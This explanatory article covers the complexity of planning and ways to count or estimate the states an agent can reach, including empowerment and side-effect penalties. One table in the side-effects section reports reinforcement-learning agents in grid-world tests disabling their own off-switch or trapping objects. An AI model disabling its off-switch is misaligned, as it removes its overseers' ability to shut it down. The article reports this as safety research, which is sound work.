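*Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning a computation into a planning problem. The conditions record what is in each cell of a computer's memory, which cell the computer is reading and which internal state it is in. Each action carries out one step of the program, and the goal is for the program to accept its input. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the goal is reachable could therefore quickly predict the outcome of any computation that fits in that memory.

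Estimating the count can be just as hard. Suppose a robot works in a kitchen with 100 two-valued features, next to a locked room with 110 light switches. If the robot can never get into the room, it can reach at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. If it can get in and flip the switches freely, it can reach at least 2¹¹⁰, about a thousand times as many. An estimate within a factor of ten would therefore show whether the robot can get into the room. Working that out may be as hard as any planning problem.

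Simplifying the actions does not always make planning easier. Bylander showed that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. If actions can make conditions true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, though they may be hard to find. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that it is still unknown whether planning is NP-complete when every action has one precondition and one effect.

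Bylander also found versions that a program can always solve quickly. In one, every action changes a single condition and may require conditions to be true but never to be false. A slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks qualifies, because the agent can always put all the blocks on the table and build up. Another version allows at most one precondition per action and limits the number of conditions in the goal. That limit makes it of little use for counting states, since a complete state specifies every condition.

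### What the difficulty depends on

Helmert and Röger state that planning has no fast method unless P = PSPACE, so the conclusion that it has none depends on the unproved assumption that P and PSPACE differ. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE, so a proof that P = PSPACE would also prove that P = NP. The more famous question of whether P = NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

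Bylander's result depends on the assumption that P and PSPACE differ, and few experts expect that assumption to fail. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved an algebraic version of the claim. If P and NP differ, so do P and PSPACE, so P and PSPACE are at least as likely to differ.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The new algorithm can also count the satisfying assignments, as the Czech site Root.cz reported in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, so it could in theory speed up counting the states that satisfy a list of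 constraints. It helps less with reachability, because planning cannot be efficiently turned into a problem in NP, such as 3-SAT, unless NP = PSPACE, as Helmert and Röger note. Fortnow does not expect practical gains either. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the main method in use today.

The hardness results also describe the worst case. With forty disks, the Tower of Hanoi has about 10¹⁹ states and a solution of about a trillion moves, but proving that every arrangement is reachable takes only a moment. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the same blog, Fortnow observes that programs now often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems, so a proof of hardness is no longer a reason to give up. A short horizon also helps, because a plan short enough to write out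 can be checked step by step, which puts the problem in NP.

Uncertainty makes planning harder. If an action can have several outcomes and the agent can see the whole state, planning is complete for the class of problems solvable in exponential time, according to results Helmert and Röger list. Theorists have proved, without relying on the unproved assumption, that such problems need exponential time in the worst case. If the agent sees only part of the state, the time grows as an exponential of an exponential.

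### When no program can give the answer

Some questions about reachable states have no general method of solution, however much time is available. Suppose the environment includes a computer with unlimited memory. The agent can reach a state in which a certain program has finished running only if that program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine correctly for every program whether it will finish. If there were one, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is that it finishes and stops if the answer is that it runs forever, so the answer would be wrong either way.

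The proof depends on unlimited memory, and so do similar results in planning. Bylander describes David Chapman's proof that planning is undecidable in a notation that lets actions create new objects, meaning that no program can always give the right answer. Later researchers showed that this holds only if there are infinitely many objects. Helmert and Röger report that planning with numerical variables is undecidable in most versions, though a 2025 result shows that it is decidable in a restricted setting with at most two such variables.

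Every real computer has finite memory, and if Hibbard is right, the whole universe has finitely many states. Limiting the count to a fixed horizon also avoids the problem, even in an environment with unlimited memory. If the agent has finitely many actions, each with finitely many outcomes that a program can compute, the program can try every sequence of actions up to the horizon and record every state each one could lead to. Turing's result therefore rules out a general method for counting the states an agent could ever reach, but not for counting those it could reach within a fixed number of steps.

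Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon considered an agent that has only probabilistic information about the current state. They proved that no program can decide in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold. This is true even when there are finitely many states, because the plan may be of any length. If the plan's length were limited, a program could try all the plans.

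### What a particular agent achieves

To find out which of the permitted states a given player can reach deliberately, testers have to name each target in turn and watch what happens. If luck or mistakes play any part, they have to repeat each test to estimate the attainment probability. The total number of steps is then at most

$$\text{cost} = \text{targets} \times \text{trials per target} \times \text{steps per trial}$$

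Testing the four-disk puzzle, with 81 targets, 100 trials for each and 15 moves per trial, takes up to 121,500 moves, or about 34 hours at one move a second. The twenty-disk puzzle has 3.5 billion targets, and the farthest is more than a million moves away. A hundred trials for each could take 3.7 × 10¹⁷ moves, or almost twelve years at a billion moves a second. At the same speed, breadth-first search would list all the states the puzzle permits in a few seconds.

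Testers can't save trials by giving a player credit for every state passed on the way to a target, since the count would again include states reached by accident. They also have to return the environment to the same starting state before each trial, which is easy in a simulation but slow or impossible when a trial breaks physical objects such as eggs. People and some programs learn as they go, so after a thousand trials the player may be much better than when testing began.

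If we know how an agent works, we can sometimes calculate the count without running the trials. For the clumsy player in the previous section, whose only weakness is fumbling, we can calculate it from the distances found by breadth-first search. But nobody has such a simple formula for a person or a large neural network.

Watching what an agent does of its own accord takes less work. Franzmeyer and colleagues replace the count for a fixed policy with the entropy of the agent's future state, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Entropy can be estimated from a random sample of runs. It never exceeds the logarithm of the count, so it gives a lower limit on the count, but this limit can be far too low. Suppose an agent ends in one state 99% of the time and is equally likely to end in any of 80 others the rest of the time. The count is 81, but the entropy is only 0.14 bits,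 which gives a lower limit of about 1.1 states. Like the count, the entropy also depends on the agent's current policy.

In the kitchen with 100 features, testing each setting just once would take 1.3 × 10³⁰ trials. Testers can avoid most of them by drawing targets at random, if they accept some sampling error.

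## Restricting the state space and working out the error

Testers who cannot try every target have to shrink the problem. They can shorten the horizon, merge states that look alike, drop features from the description, or test only some of the targets. Each restriction distorts the count and can change which agent scores highest.

The errors are easy to see in an example where the exact counts are known. Suppose a room has 20 lamps, each on or off, so it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. All the lamps start off. Agent A can switch lamps 1 to 10, and agent B can switch lamps 9 to 20. Each agent switches one lamp per step, without error. Given enough time, A can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and B can reach 2¹² = 4,096. A good restriction should still give B a higher count than A, ideally four times as high.

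### Shortening the horizon

An agent that controls k lamps can light any h of them in h steps, so the number of states it can reach within that horizon is

$$N_h = \sum_{i=0}^{h} \binom{k}{i}$$

| Steps | A | B | B with a locked panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 176 | 299 | 1 |
| 5 | 638 | 1,586 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,023 | 4,017 | 794 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,083 | 1,586 |
| 17 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

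B is ahead at every horizon, but with a horizon of one step its lead shrinks from a factor of four to 13 states against 11. The last column shows a version of B that must spend five steps unlocking a switch panel before it can light anything. This version trails A through the ninth step but eventually reaches all 4,096 states.

A shorter horizon can only lower the count, provided the count includes states that an agent reaches early. To find out how much is missing, testers can lengthen the horizon one step at a time and check whether the count levels off. In a deterministic environment, if the next step adds no new state, the list is complete, because every later step would start from the same states. This rule fails for the slower B, whose count stays at one for five steps and then rises quickly. The state description leaves out the lock on the panel, so several different situations count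 as one state.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried several horizons when they trained a helper to keep options open for another agent, the leader. They estimated the leader's options with the state count, the entropy of the leader's future state, and immediate choice, which is the entropy of the leader's next action. Immediate choice equals the entropy of the next state only if no two actions lead to the same state. In the lamp room, if each agent picks at random among its switches and doing nothing, immediate choice is 3.46 bits for A and 3.70 for B, while the full state counts correspond to 10 and 12 bits.

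Two small grids showed how the horizon affects the helper's behaviour. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper did so when it used a long horizon and gave enough weight to the future, but not when both were low. In the other grid, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. With a short horizon and a high weight on the future, the helper blocked the entrance to keep the leader out of an area with few options, which also kept the leader from the apple. Counting and entropy led to the same behaviour in both grids, so the horizon made more difference than the formula.

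A longer horizon did not help every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran an earlier empowerment-based method at horizons from 1 to 12. Its helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5, and left the dead end free only at 1 and 2. They suspect that the method's approximation of empowerment, which includes both agents, caused the variation. Testers therefore cannot assume that a somewhat longer horizon is more accurate.

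In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, because the other measures took too much computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a random one. Helpers trained to increase the leader's immediate choice enabled it to collect about as many apples as helpers trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, the helpers trained on immediate choice protected the leader better than those trained on its reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every step instead of only when a pursuer caught the leader.

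They also tested longer horizons in a task without movement, where the helper shared out three kinds of resources between two consumers with unknown tastes. Consumers failed to get what they wanted 34% of the time when the helper acted at random and 8% when it was trained on their tastes. The rate was between 7% and 8% when the helper used the count or the entropy, at a horizon of one or three. The standard deviations were about 18 percentage points, so the results do not establish which estimator is best. The results also do not show that one-step entropy approximates a long-horizon count, and a signal that works well for helping one agent may still be poor for comparing two agents.

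### Merging similar states

If the testers record only how many lamps are on, the million states merge into 21, of which A reaches 11 and B reaches 13. B still ranks above A, but its lead is much smaller. A different merger reverses the order. If lamps 9 to 20 light the ceiling, the testers might record each of lamps 1 to 8 separately but record only how many of the ceiling lamps are on. A then reaches 256 × 3 = 768 merged states, while B still reaches 13.

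The sizes of the merged states limit the error. An agent that reaches a merged state can produce at least one of the original states in it, and at most all of them. If testers record only the number of lit lamps, A's true count could be anywhere from 11 to 616,666, and B's from 13 to 910,596. These ranges overlap too much to show which agent can reach more states. Testers can narrow the ranges by checking some of the original states. For example, checking the 20 states with exactly one lamp lit shows that A can produce 10 of them and B 12.

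Theorists of reinforcement learning have proved a different kind of guarantee. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, merge states in which the agent has similar prospects. They measure these by the optimal Q-value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. If the Q-values within each merged state differ by at most ε, then

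$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{merged}}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here V* is the expected total reward under the best policy, and V^merged is what the agent gets if it plans with the merged states and acts in the original environment. The proof has three steps:

1. Merging introduces an error of up to ε at each step. Over all future steps, with discounting, the errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in any Q-value.
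2. The agent may overrate one action and underrate another by that amount, so a single wrong choice costs it at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. It may choose wrongly at every step, which divides the limit by 1 − γ once more.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because an agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would collect only 1/(1 − γ) = 100. At this discount factor, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005, and it guarantees a loss of at most 1% of the maximum only if ε is no more than 0.00005. Abel and colleagues also prove a bound for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, and that bound grows with the number of states. For the lamp room with γ = 0.99, it is informative only if ε is below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

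Even a tight bound of this kind limits the lost reward, not the error in a count. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever lamp 1 is on. The other lamps don't affect the Q-values, so the testers can merge the million states into two with ε = 0. The bound is then zero, and planning with the merged states loses no reward, but A now reaches two states and B only one.

One of the test environments in Abel and colleagues' paper has the same property. It is a grid ten cells high and four wide, where the agent can move left, right or up and earns reward at the top. Moving sideways never helps, so merging the 40 cells into 10 rows loses no reward. An agent that can only move up reaches 10 cells, and one that can also move sideways reaches all 40, but both reach all 10 rows.

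Abel and colleagues also measured how merging affects reward in practice, with γ = 0.95. In a taxi problem with 626 states, the number of states fell without any loss of reward when ε was between 0.02 and 0.025. Above that, reward dropped sharply, because the taxi earned reward only by delivering its passengers and the merged states hid information it needed to do so. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same explanation. Reward fell smoothly in a random environment of 100 states, where many policies were nearly as good as the best. A count of goals that an agent can reliably achieve might collapse as suddenly as the taxi's reward, so stable results at two similar levels of merging are weak evidence that the count will be stable at a third.

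In these experiments, the researchers also first solved each problem in full, because they needed the optimal Q-values to decide which states to merge. This works for studying the effects of merging, but it saves no work for someone who wants to avoid solving the full problem.

### Dropping features

Now suppose the testers keep only lamps 1 to 8 in the description. A scores 256 and B scores 1, so B appears unable to do anything, even though it can reach four times as many states as A in the full description.

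Dropping a feature with two values can at most halve the count. If the testers drop twelve lamps, the true count is between 1 and 4,096 times the restricted one, which gives 256 to 1,048,576 for A and 1 to 4,096 for B. B's true count is 4,096, the top of its range. If they drop only lamp 20, A scores 1,024 and B scores 2,048. A's true count can then be at most 2,048 and B's must be at least 2,048, so B cannot be behind. In general, dropping k such features cannot reverse the order of two agents if their restricted counts differ by a factor of at least 2^k, but few agents' counts differ by enough to allow dropping many features.

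Choosing the features at random removes the testers' bias, but the result then depends heavily on chance. If the testers keep eight of the 20 lamps at random, B ranks higher 56% of the time, A ranks higher 27% of the time, and they tie the remaining 17% of the time. Repeating the test with other sets of lamps would reveal the problem. Watching the whole room while the agents act would also reveal it, because B keeps switching lamps that are missing from the description.

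With more agents, testers can try a restriction in an environment small enough to count in full and check how closely the agents' ranking under the restriction matches their ranking under the full count. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A high value justifies the restriction in that environment, but it justifies the restriction in a larger one only to the extent that the agents' abilities are spread over the features in a similar way.

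Researchers sometimes drop features on purpose. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put agents in a Minecraft-inspired world of blocks and had them choose actions that increased the number of states within reach. An agent could pick up, place and destroy blocks, but the researchers distinguished outcomes only by the agent's final position. In a world of 3 × 3 × 8 cells, the count could therefore never exceed 72, however many structures the agent could build.

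Comparing only positions shaped what the agents did. An agent that could climb built staircases, one that could fly cleared a shaft through the middle, and one that could do neither mostly stood still. The last agent's count included places below it that it could dig down to but never climb out of. Salge and colleagues mention a stricter version of the measure that counts only states from which the agent can return. If they had compared whole worlds instead of positions, a new arrangement of blocks would have counted even if it gave the agent no new positions to reach.

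### Testing a sample of targets

Testers can also keep the full description and draw targets from it at random. Each random setting of the 20 lamps has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being reachable by A and a 1 in 256 chance of being reachable by B. With 100 targets, A reaches 0.10 of them on average and B reaches 0.39. Both score zero in 61% of such tests, B scores higher in about 30%, and A scores higher in about 6%. If an agent scores zero, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it can reach no more than about 31,000 of the million states, but this limit is far too loose to compare A and B.

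If an agent can reach a fraction p of all states, the relative standard error of the estimate from M random targets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pM}}$$

To bring this error down to 10%, testers need M = 100(1 − p)/p targets, which is 102,300 for A and 25,500 for B. The weaker agent, A, needs more targets because it produces fewer hits. Ranking the two agents correctly takes fewer targets than measuring their counts this accurately. With 2,000 targets, the expected number of hits is about 2 for A and 8 for B, and B gets more hits than A 96% of the time.

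Even with sampling, the computation required grows very quickly as the environment grows. In the kitchen with 100 two-valued features, an agent that controls half of them can reach 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ states. The chance that it can reach a randomly chosen target is one in 2⁵⁰, so estimating the number of reachable states with a 10% error takes about 10¹⁷ targets.

Testing the lamps one at a time takes much less work. The testers ask each agent to turn on lamp 1, then lamp 2, and so on. After 20 tests they know A controls 10 lamps and B controls 12. Multiplying two settings per lamp gives exactly 1,024 and 4,096 states, but this assumes the agent can set each lamp independently. If lamps 19 and 20 are wired together, B passes both tests but reaches only 2,048 states. If a fuse blows whenever more than three lamps are on, B still passes all 12 tests but reaches only 299 states.

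Testing the lamps in pairs would reveal the shared wire but not the fuse. Some connections are even harder to find. Suppose a circuit keeps the number of B's lit lamps even after each step by changing a second lamp whenever B switches one. This halves the number of states B can reach, yet B can still produce every setting of any eleven lamps, so only tests that cover all twelve would reveal the circuit.

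Combining the two methods works better. The 20 single tests show which lamps B can affect, and the testers then draw random targets from the 4,096 settings of those lamps. If B can set each lamp independently, it hits every target. If two lamps are wired together, it hits about half the targets, and 100 targets are enough to estimate its count of 2,048 with a standard error of 10%. Drawing from all 20 lamps would take 51,100 targets for the same precision. John Tromp estimated the number of legal chess positions in the same way, by sampling from a smaller set that is sure to contain them all. In a real environment, the testers have to know the features before they can test them singly, and the agent may control far more or far fewer combinations than its few working connections suggest.

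### Sampling actions instead of targets

Salge and colleagues (2014) did not name any targets. Their agents had 12 possible actions and looked 15 steps ahead, giving 12¹⁵, or about 15 quadrillion, possible sequences. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) had tried 10,000 random sequences in a similar world and counted the different places where the agent ended up. The 2014 study used only 1,000.

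In a deterministic world, a sample of this kind can miss states but cannot invent any, so it never gives too high a number. Let p(s) be the chance that a random sequence ends in state s. After m sequences, the expected number of different states in the sample is

$$|S| - \sum_{s \in S} (1 - p(s))^m$$

where S is the set of states within reach. Salge and colleagues tried this on invented distributions with ten outcomes each. If all ten are equally likely, 100 samples almost always find them all. If one has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 100 samples find 6.7 on average. The true count is ten in both cases, but it looks a third lower when most outcomes are rare.

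In the lamp room, suppose that a random sequence leaves each lamp the agent controls on or off with equal probability. A thousand sequences then find about 639 of A's states and 887 of B's. This correctly ranks B above A, but the ratio is 1.4 instead of 4. Doubling the sample to 2,000 raises A's result by 38% and B's by 78%, which shows that the first sample missed many states, and more of B's than of A's.

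Sampling error can also change a ranking. In one of the block worlds, where lava slowly spread across the ground, the estimates for the different actions at first all lay between 55 and 65 states, so chance could easily decide which was highest. From the same starting position, some agents ended up on an island, some dug tunnels and some dammed the lava. Salge and colleagues welcome this variety. They also welcome the bias towards states that many action sequences reach, because an agent that loses one route to such a state can take another. Both the variety and the bias are less desirable when the aim is to compare agents.

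Another approach is to choose the sequences instead of drawing them at random. *Empowerment* describes a 2011 method called impoverished empowerment, which searches a few steps ahead, keeps a small number of sequences that lead to different states, and continues only from those states. If a program splits the 15 steps into three blocks of five and keeps ten sequences from each search, it examines about 28 million sequences instead of 15 quadrillion. It will miss any state that can be reached only through the states it discarded.

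Like the other counts of what an environment permits, these samples give no credit for reaching a state on purpose.

### From every state to a single goal

Between 2018 and 2020, some AI safety researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to train agents to do a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Because nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, one approach was to penalise an agent for losing the ability to reach states. That requires a list of all the states, so the researchers then tried to use much less than a full list.

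Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared the agent's present state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

where S is the full state space and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s, which is lower the longer the agent needs to get there. Without this discount for time, in a deterministic world, R is 1 if the agent can get to x and 0 if it cannot. The sum is then simply the number of states that the agent has lost. If A smashes lamp 10 while it is off, it loses 512 of its 1,024 states.

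Tracking individual states reveals changes that a total would miss. Suppose B loses control of lamp 20 and gains control of lamp 8. It can still reach 4,096 states, but it has lost 2,048 of the old ones and gained 2,048 new ones. Krakovna and colleagues give this reason for not simply penalising a fall in empowerment.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest path to the goal required the agent to push a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, did not prevent this, because the safer way of pushing the box also made an exact return impossible. Relative reachability did prevent it, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable. But the exact calculation compares all pairs of states, and the lamp room already has about 1.1 trillion pairs. They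 write that the calculation is not tractable beyond grid worlds and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions besides its real one, and penalises any action that changes how much reward it could still collect under them:

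$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

Q_i is the Q-value under the i-th auxiliary function, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each function assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The researchers used 30 functions by default but found five were enough to keep a crate out of a corner. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal correlates with the ability to achieve others, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random functions.

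They also compared different versions of the penalty in five grid worlds, each of which tempted the agent to do one undesirable thing:

| Method | What the agent still did |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Trapped the crate, bumped into a person, disabled its off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Disabled its off-switch, put a rescued vase back in danger |
| Attainable utility preservation | None of the five |
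| The same, penalising only losses | Disabled its off-switch |
| The same, compared with never having acted | Put a rescued vase back in danger |
| The same, compared with the starting state | Disabled its off-switch, interfered with a moving pallet |

The new method did best, but Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The better behaviour therefore probably did not come from replacing states with random goals, although doing so reduced the computation. The method still needed a list of states, because the random functions assigned a number to every state.

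Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) removed that requirement in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. An agent first explored at random and recorded 100,000 views of its surroundings. A neural network then learned to compress each view into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The researchers measured damage by how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task, and compared this with the damage done by an agent trained without a penalty.

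| Task | Damage compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A single goal was enough to reduce the damage in all four tasks, though by very different amounts. The results depended on which environments the game happened to generate, and the researchers tested the agents in the environments they had trained them in. When they replaced the learned number with a random combination of the pixels, damage fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others.

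The researchers tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary functions, each serving as a goal, on the first task. The agents with four and eight did worse, the opposite of the result in the grid worlds, and the researchers could not explain why. This casts doubt on improving an estimate of general ability by adding goals, although the cause may be the agent's training instead of the sampling, since each goal requires its own learned Q-values and errors in those affect the penalty.

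Testers can also rank the lamp agents using a few goals. Suppose a reward function gives each lamp a random value between 0 and 1, and the reward is the sum of the values of the lamps that are on. Each agent does best by lighting every lamp it controls, and B gets a higher reward than A with about 79% of such functions. If testers add up the results from five functions, B scores higher about 97% of the time. But the test would not detect that two lamps are wired together, because the best plan turns both on anyway. It also works only because the reward is a sum over lamps, so the testers have again used their knowledge of the features.

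Later work has kept the idea and looked for other ways to supply the goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do tasks that someone might give it later, which reduces defining side effects to defining possible future tasks. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three remaining limits of attainable utility preservation: someone has to compute the auxiliary value functions, there is no principled way to set the strength of the penalty, and the method has no formal guarantee.

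## Measuring control in bits instead of counting states

A state count gives equal weight to an outcome that an agent can produce every time and one that it produces only by luck. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment, a measure in bits to which an unreliable action adds less than a reliable one.

### From uncertainty to empowerment

If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy, or uncertainty in bits, is

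$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that is certainly on has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

If A stands for an agent's actions and S for the state they lead to, mutual information is the average amount that an observer could learn about either one from the other. It depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always does the same thing scores zero, since its actions leave nothing to learn. Channel capacity removes this dependence, because it is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce. The n-step empowerment of a state is the capacity from sequences of n actions to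 the state n steps later:

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's later sensor reading instead of the state, which makes no difference if the sensors show the whole state.

In a deterministic world, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The actions determine the final state, so H(S|A) is zero, and H(S) is highest when all reachable states are equally likely. In the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, 81 states are reachable in fifteen moves, so empowerment is log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits.

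Choosing action sequences with equal probability does not usually achieve the maximum. Of the six ways to play two moves from 0000, two lead back to 0000, and choosing equally among the six gives the final state an entropy of 2.25 bits. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that the best choice gives each sequence a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state. The two sequences that return to 0000 then have probability 1/10 each, and the others have 1/5 each. This makes all five final states equally likely and raises the entropy to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

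Because of this equality, empowerment depends on the definition of a state just as the count does. Klyubin and colleagues also added a box to their unlimited grid, which the agent could push. When the sensor recorded only the agent's position, five-step empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also recorded the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 combinations of the two positions.

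### Ten lamps with faulty wiring

The two measures come apart when actions can fail. Suppose an agent can set ten lamps as it likes, but faulty wiring then flips each lamp with probability p, independently of the others. The best way to choose the settings makes on and off equally likely for each lamp, so each lamp's final state has an entropy of 1 bit. Part of that entropy comes from the wiring and has to be subtracted:

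$$C = 10\,\big[\,1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,\big]$$

With p = 0.1, the wiring accounts for 0.469 bits per lamp, which leaves 0.531 bits per lamp and 5.3 bits in total.

| Chance that a lamp flips | Possible states | Capacity in bits | Chance of producing a chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1,024 | 9.2 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 1,024 | 1.2 | 3% |
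| 0.5 | 1,024 | 0 | 0.1% |

The count stays at 1,024 even when the agent has no influence, because the wiring alone can produce every setting. A count with a threshold for the chance of success responds to noise, but abruptly. At p = 0.1, it is 1,024 with a threshold of 20% and zero with a threshold of 50%. Capacity falls gradually as noise increases, without requiring a threshold. A capacity of 5.3 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 40 states without error, though the agent can't necessarily produce 40 settings reliably.

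If p rises to 0.9, the capacity is 5.3 bits again. An agent that knows about the wiring can aim for the opposite of what it wants, while one that doesn't will get nearly every lamp wrong. Both have the same empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over every way of acting, including ways that would never occur to the agent. The three orbiting stars therefore add to an agent's empowerment even if it can nudge them but not predict them. If the stars obey deterministic laws and the agent can repeat its nudges exactly, every distinct outcome counts in full.

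These calculations assume that the agent chooses all its actions in advance. An agent that can look between steps may be able to reset a lamp that has flipped. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. This version also measures the information in the whole path of states instead of the last state. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, so two moves from 0000 give log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits.

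### Calculating empowerment exactly

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972, finds the capacity when the probability of each outcome is known. It works in rounds, as *Empowerment* describes:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate how far the outcomes it leads to differ from the average outcome. For a sequence a and outcomes s, this is

$$d_a = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a')}$$

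3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $2^{d_a}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Sequences with distinctive outcomes become more likely.
4. Average $d_a$ over all sequences, using their current probabilities, to estimate the empowerment. Return to step 2 until the estimate hardly changes.

For two moves from 0000, each of the six sequences starts with a probability of 1/6. The two that return to 0000 have d = log₂ 3, and the other four have d = log₂ 6. Step 3 multiplies the first two probabilities by 3 and the others by 6. Rescaling gives 1/10 for each of the first two sequences and 1/5 for each of the other four. These are already the best probabilities, but in noisy worlds finding them usually takes many rounds.

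A program has to store and update a probability for every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende say the amount of computation is proportional to N^K × S², for N actions, K steps and S states. With three moves available in nearly every state, fifteen moves in the Tower of Hanoi allow about 14 million sequences, and the formula gives about 10¹¹ operations. Breadth-first search needs only 240 moves to list the same 81 states, so in a deterministic world, counting the states and taking the logarithm requires far less computation. Researchers still use the algorithm for small noisy problems. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies it separately to each state, because knowing the empowerment of one state doesn't help calculate that of the next.

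### Estimating empowerment from samples

Mohamed and Rezende avoided the list of states by training a neural network to work backwards. The network, called a decoder, receives the first and last states and estimates the probability of each action sequence that could have connected them. If it can usually identify the right sequence, the actions must have had a distinctive effect. Writing q for the decoder's probabilities, they use the inequality

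$$I(A;S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s')\big]$$

The two sides are equal if q gives the true probabilities, and any error in q makes the right-hand side smaller. For the ten lamps with p = 0.1, a decoder that is 90% confident that each lamp shows its intended setting gives the correct value of 5.3 bits. One that is 99% confident gives only 3.2 bits, because each mistake lowers the total by much more.

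Training alternates between improving the decoder on recorded experience and changing the distribution of action sequences to raise the bound. The method requires only this experience, not the transition probabilities. Mohamed and Rezende tested it with five-step horizons in worlds of up to 400 states, where they could also calculate exact values with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In a world with two rooms, the method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. They then used it in worlds with movable boxes, a lock and key, spreading lava and a predator. These worlds were too large for exact calculation, so they could check only whether the results looked sensible.

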